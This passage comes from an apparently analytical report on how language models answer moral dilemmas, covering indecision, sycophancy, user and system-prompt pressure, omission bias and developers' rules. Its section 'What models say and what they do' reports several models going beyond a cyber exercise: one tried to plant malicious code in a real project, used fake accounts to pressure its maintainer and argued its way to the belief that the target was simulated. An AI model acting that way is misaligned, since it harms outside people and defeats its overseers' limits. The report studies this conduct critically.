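The researchers conclude that fine-tuning doesn't fully teach models when indecision is appropriate, but the test was hard. The models' input described the two patients but not the person deciding, so the models couldn't distinguish people who often chose to flip a coin from people who never did. If people flipped 30% of the time, as in the earlier survey, a program that flipped at random would be wrong in about 70% of its flips. The models probably learned that people often flip, but learned less about which pairs of patients lead them to do so.

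Giving models examples of a person's decisions didn't solve the problem. The researchers put 20 of someone's decisions in the prompt and asked the model to predict 20 more. On forced choices, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% without the examples to 57% with them. A decision tree trained on the same 20 decisions reached 77%, so the examples did contain useful information about the person's preferences.

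### Difficult decisions, uniform choices

Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025), in *Crocodile Tears*, asked models how difficult a decision was as well as what they would choose. The paper first appeared as a working paper and later in the journal *AI and Ethics*. It uses a test that depends on *sacred values*, such as human life or the protection of nature, which people refuse to trade for ordinary benefits. The test has three kinds of decision:

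- A *taboo trade-off* sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as factory safety against higher profits.
- A *tragic trade-off* sets two sacred values against each other, such as factory safety against less pollution.
- A *routine trade-off* involves only ordinary values, such as a better-paid job against a shorter commute.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 90B and DeepSeek-V3 each took the test 15 times in April 2025. In the taboo trade-offs, all 60 answers favoured the sacred value. In the tragic trade-offs, 52 answers favoured option 1 (worker safety or flood protection), two favoured option 2, and six were exactly in the middle. In the routine trade-offs, which the models rated about as difficult as the tragic ones, 31 answers were in the middle.

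Hubbard and colleagues accuse the models of crocodile tears, because the models appear to agonise over a decision but almost always favour the same values. The Ash Center's press release *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity* describes the models' "sweeping, decisive choices" and contrasts them with those of people, who supposedly choose almost at random in tragic trade-offs.

The original human data don't fit that contrast very well. Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, gave the test to 84 students in Zurich. The table compares the averages from their first experiment with the models' averages. Both scales run from 1 to 7, and on the choice scale 1 is firmly in favour of option 1, 4 is neutral, and 7 is firmly in favour of option 2.

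| Trade-off | Difficulty: students | Difficulty: models | Choice: students | Choice: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.34 | 2.30 | 1.26 (flood), 1.59 (safety) | 1.48 |
| Tragic | 5.25 | 4.69 | 3.71 (flood), 2.79 (safety) | 2.65 |
| Routine | 2.89 | 4.93 | 5.27 | 3.45 |

In the tragic trade-off between worker safety and pollution, the students clearly leaned towards safety, almost as much as the models leaned towards option 1 overall. Random choices by about 40 students would be very unlikely to produce an average as low as 2.79. The students were close to neutral only in the flood scenario. Hanselmann and Tanner didn't analyse the choices further, so their results don't show how many students favoured each side.

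The models' average of 2.65 is slightly closer to neutral than to a firm preference, and their preferences were much firmer in the taboo trade-offs. The figure of 52 out of 60 includes every answer below the midpoint as a choice of option 1, however slight the preference. Some of the uniformity could also come from a bias towards the first option, because the safety option always came first in the tragic trade-offs. In the routine trade-off, where the students leaned towards option 2, only three of the 60 model answers did.

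The students rated the job decision easy and the tragic decisions hard, while the models on average rated them about equally hard. GPT-4o followed the human pattern, rating tragic decisions hardest and taboo decisions easiest, in 13 of its 15 runs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only once. Despite the similar ratings for routine and tragic decisions, the models gave a neutral answer in 52% of the routine trade-offs but only 10% of the tragic ones. Boerstler and colleagues found that people tend to change their answers more often on close calls. A model's difficulty rating seems to be a much weaker sign of how settled its choice is.

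The experiment doesn't prove that the models were being deceptive, because it didn't look for evidence that their difficulty ratings misrepresented something about how they reached their decisions. A decision can be difficult because the sacrifice is serious, even when the better option is clear. The students rated the choice between worker safety and pollution as the hardest of all (5.52) but leaned towards safety. A doctor who always treats the most urgent patient first may still find the choice painful.

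### Both sides at length, then the same answer

A model can hedge heavily in its prose and still make the same choice almost every time. A user can't see this consistency from one reply, only by asking the same question many times. In the timesheet case, a model might spend four paragraphs on honesty, compassion and the colleague's dying father, say that reasonable people disagree, and then cautiously recommend reporting her. If it recommends this in 59 of 60 runs, the user was almost certain to get that answer, even though the reply made the decision sound close.

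A model can also sound confident when its answers are split fairly close to evenly. It might answer "Report her" without qualification in 35 of 60 runs and "Say nothing" just as bluntly in the other 25. The tone of the one answer a user sees is therefore a poor guide to how consistently the model gives it.

To make doubt more visible, *Who Gets the Kidney?* recommends that systems show several plausible recommendations with calibrated frequencies. Those frequencies would have to come from a separate estimate of how people divide on the question, because the count of GPT-4o's own answers would be 60 to 0 for most of the kidney pairs, even though some people would choose the other patient or flip a coin. The fine-tuning results suggest that models can learn people's usual choices more easily than they can learn when people hesitate.

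## Do models keep to a position under pressure and in action?

GPT-4o chose the same kidney patient in nearly all of its 60 runs, but the conversation was the same each time. Models hold their positions much less well in ordinary situations where a user objects to the answer, the other person in a quarrel gives the same model their own account, or the model has a task to finish and nobody asks for its opinion. Many tell both people in a quarrel that they did nothing wrong, and several recent models carried on with attacks that they called harmful when researchers asked about them.

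### Both sides of a quarrel

Sycophancy is flattering the user or agreeing with them too much. It's hard to detect in moral advice, because a model that takes the user's side may have judged that the user is right. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, addressed this problem by showing models the same conflict from both sides. They took 1,591 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" in which the forum's readers had decided that the poster was not at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. The models could answer each version only with "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole).

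In one original post, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. Gemini 1.5 Flash sided with the daughter both times, while GPT-4o told each of them that she was not at fault.

| Model | Pairs in which it cleared both people |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% |
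| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% |

The 11 models averaged 48%, with the four proprietary models at 23% and the seven open ones at 62%. Size had no consistent effect within a model family. The 8B and 70B Llama models scored almost the same, but the larger Mistral model cleared both people more often than the smaller one.

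Clearing both people in a conflict is a contradiction only if one of them was at fault. The forum has a verdict for conflicts in which nobody was at fault, "no assholes here", but the one-word format did not allow it. A model that rarely blames anyone would therefore get a high score without favouring the user. Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing conflicts in which readers had clearly picked a side, but those readers had seen only one account. They assert that people would endorse only one side of each conflict, but their main results do not include how often people clear both sides.

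Another of their experiments suggests that flattery isn't the main cause. They rewrote the posts in the third person, so that there was no user to please. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 67% to 68%. If the models had been deferring to the user, both rates should have dropped a lot. More likely, the models accept whichever account they are given, no matter who gives it. Someone who asks about their own quarrel gets the same answer either way, but a less flattering tone wouldn't fix this problem. The model would need to ask what the other person would say.

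Wang's five-week course project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. When Wang kept only the faithful versions, the measured rate fell by 13 percentage points. If the mother's account leaves out the insult, a model can reasonably clear her, because it is judging a different story. But people who have behaved badly often leave out the worst part, so the flawed posts may resemble actual requests for advice, even though they are a poor test of consistency.

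Wang also tested DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. R1 cleared both people in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning probably reduces the problem here too, but most of it remains.

A model's one-word verdicts can differ considerably from what it writes at greater length. In free text, the models accepted both people's framing of the conflict in 76% of pairs on average. GPT-5 did so in 81%, although its one-word verdicts had cleared both people in only 22%. Accepting both framings is a lesser fault than giving incompatible verdicts, because both accounts can be true but incomplete. Cheng and colleagues tested the models through developer tools, whereas most people use an app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that companies commonly optimise their apps for warmth and rapport, so rates may differ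 there.

### When the user objects

In ELEPHANT, the model replies only once, so the user never challenges its verdict. In a real conversation, the user can say "I disagree", and the model may then reverse its verdict. Whether that is a fault depends on what the user has added. A bare objection adds almost no information, especially on a dilemma, where some disagreement is to be expected. But if the user adds that the colleague has been padding her timesheet for years and that someone else is now under suspicion, a sensible adviser might well change the advice.

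A test that only counts reversals can't distinguish these cases, and it would give its best score to a model that never listens. A better design asks for a verdict, then randomly assigns one of several follow-ups. Suppose three invented models have each advised against reporting the colleague, and reverse that advice at these rates:

| The user's follow-up | Deferential model | Stubborn model | Responsive model |
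|---|---|---|---|
| "Please answer again." | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| "I disagree." | 60% | 11% | 14% |
| "I disagree. She joined the company in March." | 62% | 11% | 15% |
| "She has done this for years, and someone else is getting the blame." | 65% | 13% | 70% |

The first row measures how often the verdict changes by chance, so only the increase above 10% can be attributed to the objection. The third row tests whether a sentence that only looks like a reason is enough to change the verdict. In the last row, the deferential model and the responsive model reverse about equally often, so a study that used only strong arguments could not distinguish them.

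The test should also apply pressure in the other direction, to models that have advised reporting her. A model with omission bias might readily switch to "keep quiet" but resist switching to reporting, so a test in only one direction would make it look either much too pliable or admirably firm.

The effect of pressure also depends on how close the decision was. In Huang's model of format effects, a push of a given size changes many more answers when the stance is near zero, and the same should be true of a push from a user. Similarly, Wang found in the two-sided test that changes to the prompt had the most effect when the model was already uncertain. A fair comparison of two models' resistance to pressure would therefore match them on how evenly their first answers were split. Single-reply tests can't measure any of this, so ELEPHANT's 48% isn't the chance that a model will back down when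 someone disagrees with it.

### Training a model to argue

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether a model that argues well also judges well and needs less from the user to reach a verdict. They trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, on moral arguments that it wrote and judged itself.

The researchers took their dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. A larger Gemma model extracted 185 candidates and expressed the two duties in each as logical statements. A logic solver then confirmed that in 156 of them a person could fulfil either duty but not both. The researchers paired each of these with each of five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and Kant's duty-based ethics, to make 780 prompts.

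For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers arguing from the assigned theory. It then compared every pair of answers for the quality of the argument, once in each order, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie. From these 56 comparisons, the researchers estimated a strength $s$ for each answer, using a formula that allows for ties:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\nu e^{s_j}},\qquad \nu>1$$

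A larger ν makes ties more common. With ν = 2, two equally strong answers would each win a third of the time and tie the remaining third. The reward was an answer's strength minus a penalty for being longer than its rivals, and training made an answer more likely if its reward was above the average for the other seven answers. The procedure rewarded the model for arguing well, whether or not its verdict was correct.

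The training changed how the model wrote. It used "must" and "should" much more, and "because" and "even if" less. The researchers then tested it on the scenarios that Scherrer and colleagues wrote, on posts from ELEPHANT, and on a set of fables:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous scenarios) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
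| Clears both people in a quarrel | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but it cleared both people about as often as before and did slightly worse on the fables. A researcher who tested only whether its verdicts stayed the same when the options were reordered would have concluded that its moral judgment had improved.

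The paper's subtitle calls the trained model "decisive but pliable". "Pliable" means that it accepted the user's description of a situation more often; the researchers did not test whether it gave way when a user objected. They suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will base them on the most readily available premise, usually the one in the prompt. That is plausible, but they didn't check whether decisiveness and pliability increased together during training.

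The evidence for pliability is also the weakest part of the results. The rise was only 2.3 points when the model scored its own replies, and 4.3 points when a larger Gemma model scored them. The two judges often disagreed about individual replies and flagged framing at very different rates, so De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trust the direction of the change but not its size. They ran each version of the training only once. However, two variants produced a similar split between consistency and judgment: one used invented dilemmas, and the other also trained the model's private reasoning.

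The gain in consistency didn't require training. With four well-chosen examples in the prompt, the untrained model changed its verdict with the order of the options in only 2.1% of cases. It also cleared both people less often (26.8%), but it accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts. The trained model didn't become consistent in general. When it judged other people's arguments, its preference changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

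### Instructions the user can't see

A company that builds an app on a model can also put pressure on it through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. Philosophy Bench, a benchmark by Benedict Brady, tests how such instructions affect a model's responses to 100 everyday dilemmas, mostly about whether to carry out a request. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline, and in another, a doctor tries to get round the rules to enrol a minor in a cancer study.

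The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 carried out 24% of the requests that would break a moral duty. Claude models differed most from the others on honesty, and would decline a task rather than lie. xAI's Grok 4.2 showed little moral reflection and carried out requests that other models declined. Declining a task on moral grounds makes a model's verdict quite clear, so it does not count as refusing to take a position on a moral question.

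System prompts with instructions to reason from duties or from outcomes shifted Gemini 3.1 Pro the most. Gemini also declined more tasks under either instruction, so part of the shift may be caution triggered by any mention of ethics. Across all the model families, duty-based instructions made the models much more sceptical of outcome-based arguments, while the reverse effect was weaker.

It is unclear whether a model should resist this kind of pressure. A hospital may have good reason to want an assistant that sticks strictly to the rules, and following the hospital's instructions is different from giving in to a user who just repeats an objection. But two apps built on the same model can then give a person opposite advice, and the person won't be able to tell why from the advice.

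The figures are rough. The 24% would have a margin of error of about eight points either way even if all 100 scenarios had involved a breach of duty. Three models, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also decided the scores by majority vote, so two of the models with the most notable results helped to grade those results.

### What models say and what they do

Philosophy Bench mostly shows what a model does with a single request. An incident in July 2026 let researchers compare a model's stated judgments with its conduct during a much longer task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*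 (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

In the most serious run, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project unrelated to the exercise and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated, so the attack could have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. A long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer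 was a real person outside the exercise. They either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 facts added. This is the opposite of giving in to a bare objection, because the new facts should have changed the model's decision but changed only its answer.

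An explicit instruction had much more effect. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples. So the model usually followed an explicit prohibition, but it did not reliably reach the same conclusion from the facts.

Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they stated that attacking would harm real people. They were Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

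One explanation is that a direct question raises the moral issue, while a task lets the model ignore it. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned possible real-world harm in only 11–57% of the runs where the model attacked. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the models mentioned the harm and still attacked.

Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect what they call motivated reasoning. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files too. The researchers identified 15 such invalid arguments, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model, including less capable ones, so lack of ability is unlikely to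 be the cause. The researchers think the task itself pushed the model toward this conclusion, and they found that Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on. But they had no access to the details of its training and describe their evidence on causes as indirect.

None of this is a moral dilemma by the definition used here, since few reasonable people would defend attacking a stranger's software to finish an exercise. That makes the result a bigger problem for research that relies on asking models for verdicts. If a model's answer in such a clear case doesn't predict what it does, its answer to a dilemma probably won't either, at least in long technical tasks like these.

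The researchers also built 100 simulated exercises to measure how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 attempted a full attack on an outside target in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 4.8 in 8%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. However, GPT-5.5 usually held back because of practical obstacles, not because it judged the attack to be wrong, and it had often continued the attack that Mythos 5 began. Newer Claude models more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, so their better conduct may not carry over to tasks they think are real. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet.

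## How do training and developers' rules shape these answers?

Training a model to be a chat assistant probably causes much of its bias towards inaction and towards answering "no", though the direct evidence comes from one model family. The source of hedging is more obvious, because OpenAI has asked for something close to it in its written rules since 2023. Developers' rules explain only some of what researchers have measured, since nobody seems to have asked for a model that answers "no" to both a question and its opposite.

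### Three versions of Llama

After finding omission bias and a lean towards "no" in four chat models, Cheung and colleagues used their fourth study to look for the source. As Dolan describes it, they compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: one that had only been through pretraining, Meta's chat version, and Centaur, which other researchers trained on about 10 million responses from people in 160 psychology experiments. The chat version showed strong omission and yes-no biases, and the other two did not.

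All three versions learned from the same pretraining text, so that text alone can't explain the difference. Centaur helps rule out the explanation that any further training would produce the biases. The remaining explanation is something in the process Meta used to turn Llama into an assistant. Cheung and colleagues write that the biases "likely arise from fine-tuning models for chatbot applications".

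That process includes example conversations, human preferences between replies, and training to avoid harmful answers. The comparison doesn't separate these, so it can't show which one is responsible. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that asking people to rate replies won't detect such biases, and that developers need systematic tests for inconsistency. 404 Media quotes the paper's harsher statement that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

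Raters could miss the yes-no bias if each sees only one wording of a dilemma. Suppose one rater sees the question "Should I report her?" and the reply "No, she's going through enough already." Another sees "Should I keep this to myself?" and "No, your employer deserves to know." Both may give high marks, because the first reply seems kind and the second principled, and neither can tell that the model has contradicted itself. The study didn't test this explanation.

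Alternatively, the lean towards "no" may have been present before the chat training but too faint to detect. In Huang's model of format effects, a small push from the wording affects a decisive model much more than an indecisive one. Suppose both versions of Llama are neutral on a dilemma (θ = 0) and the wording pushes each of them slightly (m = 0.1). If the pretrained version is indecisive (s = 1), its answers to the two wordings differ by 5 percentage points. If the chat version is decisive (s = 0.1), they differ by 46. Chat training would still be responsible for the contradictory advice, but it would have amplified a lean instead of creating one, so the remedy might be different.

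Evidence from one model family can show that chat training is able to have this effect, but not that it does so at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which use their own data and methods and rarely release a pretrained version for comparison. Huang's results offer some indirect support. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned heavily towards "no" and GPT-5.4 mini hardly leaned at all. Developers pretrain on broadly similar text, so such a large difference is consistent with post-training being the cause, although the two models also differ in size and design.

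Other experiments confirm that further training can shift these behaviours in either direction. A small Gemma model became more decisive after training on its own arguments, while four models that had never chosen to flip a coin began doing so after training on people's decisions about kidney allocation.

### Bigger models, less omission bias

A developer's large and small models differ in how biased they are. If the developer trains them in similar ways, chat training is probably not the only cause of the bias. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chat models, including a smaller and a larger one from each of three families.

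They had a language model write two versions of each of Scherrer and colleagues' ambiguous scenarios. In one scenario, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, he is waiting for your decision, and the question is whether you will tell him to do it. In the second, he is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop him. If you answer "no" to both, the deer lives and suffers in one version and dies in the other, so your only consistent choice is to do nothing. The researchers count two "no" answers as omission bias and two "yes" answers as action bias.

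| Model | "No" to both versions | "Yes" to both versions | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

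The larger model had the lower rate in every family, and in Llama the difference was more than fourfold. By contrast, Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more likely to recommend stepping in twice than staying out twice.

However, OMIT can't establish that a model has an "omission bias". Doing nothing always means answering "no", so a model with no preference for inaction but a strong lean towards the word "no" would get the same score. The rewritten dilemmas that Cheung and colleagues used separate the two biases, but OMIT doesn't, so the drop with size could be a drop in either.

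The rates also depend on which dilemmas the researchers kept. They had a language model answer as five kinds of ethicist, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian, and selected the 218 of 657 scenarios in which at least two consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models' rates averaged about 30% on the selected scenarios and about 12% on a sample of the rest, as one would expect if wording has more influence on close calls. Since Study 4 used different dilemmas, the 11% for Llama 3.1 70B doesn't contradict the strong biases found there.

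Prompts can partly undo the effects of training. Lee and colleagues tested four kinds of added instructions. Those that had the model consider moral principles before answering "yes" or "no" reduced the double "no" answers and made outcomes more consistent. In some cases, though, omission bias fell while action bias rose.

### When ChatGPT changes its mind

Training also differs from one release to the next, so a user of the same app may get different moral advice without knowing why. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, sent the switch and footbridge questions 1,000 times each to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released four months later. They asked for a yes or no, and checked that the model had understood the case by also asking how many people would die.

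| Case and model | Yes | No | Evasive answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Switch, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

An evasive answer here discusses the problem's complexity without reaching a yes or no. The researchers attribute most of the outright refusals to OpenAI's restrictions on violent content, so o1-mini's 33.1% may not reflect moral reluctance. With refusals excluded, o1-mini recommended pushing the man about 60% of the time.

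Pfeffer and colleagues call this a utilitarian turn and suggest two possible causes. Models that reason better may be more likely to weigh five lives against one, because individual rights are harder to calculate with. Or the developers' own ethical views may have influenced the training. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because o1-mini differs from GPT-4o in size and training as well as reasoning, and the researchers tested only one wording of each dilemma.

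Himmelreich's later tests undermine the switch result, because GPT-4o's reluctance disappeared when the prompt described the case instead of naming it. The change from 41.5% to 99.2% therefore mostly reflects how the two models respond to a famous name. The footbridge result has held up better, since GPT-4o still rejected the push, while the later o3-mini usually endorsed it when the prompt described the case. The models do differ, but one dilemma and one company's products are weak evidence that smarter models are more utilitarian.

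Changes in ChatGPT's answers are a practical concern whatever their cause. Pfeffer and colleagues point out that people trust the ChatGPT brand rather than a particular version, and tend to assume that an update is an improvement. Someone who got a firm "no" one month and a "yes" the next would have no way to tell whether OpenAI had intended the change.

### What OpenAI told its raters

Some of the hedging in GPT-4-class models was intentional. OpenAI's February 2023 post *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* included part of its instructions to reviewers, who rate possible replies during post-training. On controversial topics, OpenAI asked them to prefer replies that offered to describe the views of different people and movements, and to mark down replies that took a side or judged one group to be good or bad. If a user asked for an argument for a position, the model should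 usually write it.

These instructions mainly concerned politics and "culture war" topics, but a model learns from thousands of rated examples rather than a list of topics, so habits it picks up from questions about abortion or immigration can spread to a question about a colleague's timesheet. The heavily qualified replies that Ghafouri and colleagues recorded in May 2023, and the disclaimers that Röttger and colleagues found in nearly all of GPT-4's answers in January 2024, look a lot like what the reviewers had been asked to reward. The timing fits, but neither team had access to the training, so they couldn't check whether the instructions were the cause.

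In the GPT-4 system card, a safety document published with the model in March 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 still tended to hedge. It also reported early signs that hedging could lead users to rely on the model too much, because a cautious tone made it seem trustworthy. So the company regarded hedging partly as a fault while its own reviewer instructions encouraged balance. The two positions are compatible, since a model can describe several views of abortion without qualifying every sentence, but the distinction is subtle and hard to teach through ratings.

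### Misgendering and nuclear war

A model can also be too firm, as Google discovered in early 2024. Users of its Gemini app asked whether it would be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a well-known trans woman, if that were the only way to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Gemini answered that it would not. The exchange spread widely, along with complaints about the app's historically inaccurate images. Jenner said she would not mind being misgendered in those circumstances. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of Gemini's responses had shown bias and were unacceptable.

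Hardly anyone would defend the other side, so this isn't a moral dilemma in the sense used here. As in Plato's example of the borrowed weapon, one duty plainly outweighs the other. Gemini had most likely learned a good rule about respecting people and applied it to a case where almost any rule should be set aside. A handful of screenshots can't show how often it would have given that answer, or whether different wording would have changed it.

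The episode influenced how developers think about neutrality. Under a rule against taking sides, the model would have given an equally absurd reply, surveying perspectives on whether to let the world be destroyed. A developer that wants its model to stay neutral therefore has to say when the model should take a side, and OpenAI later used almost the same question to do so.

### The Model Spec, 2024 to 2026

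In May 2024, OpenAI replaced its scattered guidance with the Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists defaults including "Assume an objective point of view", "Don't try to change anyone's mind" and "Express uncertainty". A model that followed all three on a moral question would describe the disagreement and say it was unsure, without taking a position.

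OpenAI rewrote the document substantially in February 2025. According to a news article on TechYes, OpenAI used the new version to move away from extreme caution on controversial topics and encourage models to "seek the truth together" with users. In that version, OpenAI (2025) also said it preferred to make as many instructions as possible easy to override, to avoid being paternalistic.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers moral questions most clearly in its October 2025 version. Under that version, the assistant should follow the evidence on factual questions. On moral questions, such as "Should euthanasia be legal?", it should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". But if the question is about a fundamental violation of human rights, such as whether genocide is justified, the assistant should clearly call the practice wrong.

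In this report's terms, OpenAI asks its models to hedge on contested moral questions and forbids them to refuse. Under the heading "No topic is off limits", it argues that declining to discuss a polarising subject is itself an agenda, because it "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". A reply may open with "I don't have any opinions on that" if it then offers the different perspectives. That opening is very close to the stock disclaimer that Röttger and colleagues repeatedly found in earlier models' replies.

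OpenAI adds that the assistant should avoid "false neutrality" where there is no real moral ambiguity. In one of its examples, a user asks whether misgendering one person would be okay if it could stop a nuclear war, and demands a one-word answer. OpenAI gives "Yes" as the correct answer and counts both "No" and a paragraph about the complexity of the issue as violations.

OpenAI's advice is odder for a user who insists on a verdict. In its example, the user says that the assistant has to pick a side in a debate or the user will be punished. In the approved reply, the assistant flips an imaginary coin and announces that it has landed on "YES". The joke humours the user while making clear that the answer means nothing, but a researcher who scored replies by looking for a yes or no would record it as a firm verdict in favour. Röttger and colleagues had used a similar threat in their prompts.

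Personal decisions get similar treatment. According to OpenAI's release notes, the October 2025 update added a section called "Respect real-world ties". In one of its examples, a user asks, "Should I break up with him?" The approved reply begins "Only you can decide what's right for you" and asks when things started to change. The reply that says yes is marked as a violation because it "answers the question for the user". The section is about emotional reliance on chatbots, so the example may not apply to every personal question, but a model trained on it could easily learn to apply it to all of them.

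Neutrality is only a default. A developer can instruct the model to argue against affirmative action, and the model should then begin its answer with a plain "No". OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. Users can also change the default, which makes it harder to test whether the models obey the document. A researcher who demands a verdict has arguably overridden the default.

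One line in the 2025 version seems likely to encourage omission bias. When two of the rules that nobody can override conflict, "the model should default to inaction." The line covers the model's own actions when OpenAI's strictest rules conflict, not its advice to a person about a colleague or a dying parent. It also can't explain the results of Cheung and colleagues, who tested models from 2024. Still, rules of this kind might be a good place to start looking for the origin of a general preference for doing nothing, since training can lead a model to apply a rule more broadly than intended.

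OpenAI says it favors neutrality because it worries about its own influence. The Model Spec describes forming opinions as a core part of human autonomy and gives the assistant's purpose as "to assist humanity, not to shape it". OpenAI concedes that the policy may be controversial because the assistant will sometimes stay neutral on things some people consider plainly wrong.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The passage is about obeying instructions, so it doesn't directly defend hedging when users ask for advice. OpenAI also argues that greater intelligence won't settle such matters, because models often work in areas with no single moral answer that everyone can accept.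 Someone has to choose the trade-offs, and OpenAI would rather do so in a public document that people can criticise.

Staying neutral on euthanasia while condemning slavery also requires a moral judgment that one question is open and the other is closed. OpenAI makes such a judgment every time it adds an example to the list. Its claim must therefore be the more modest one that it should judge as little as it can and take a position only where nearly everyone agrees.

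The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that models now need to understand human values well enough to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI organised the new version around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its style rules and now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant".

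Human agency is the value that bears most directly on moral advice. OpenAI defines it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This restates the old argument for neutrality in more positive terms, but it could also support a franker model, because hearing a clear opinion and the reasons for it can help a person think. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old one line by line and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. This is a serious weakness for moral dilemmas, which are difficult by definition.

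### Claude's constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a document it calls a constitution. The 2023 version was a list of principles that the model used to criticise and choose between its own draft replies. The January 2026 version is a long essay about the character Anthropic hopes Claude will have and the reasons behind it. Claude 3.5 and the other GPT-4-class Claude models came earlier, so the new document can't account for how they behaved.

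Anthropic asks Claude to treat moral questions as open, to spread its confidence over several moral views instead of adopting a single theory, and to revise its principles and intuitions in light of each other. Anthropic's guidance on honesty limits the hedging this could encourage. Claude may phrase a hard truth kindly or openly decline to answer, but it should generally avoid being deliberately vague.

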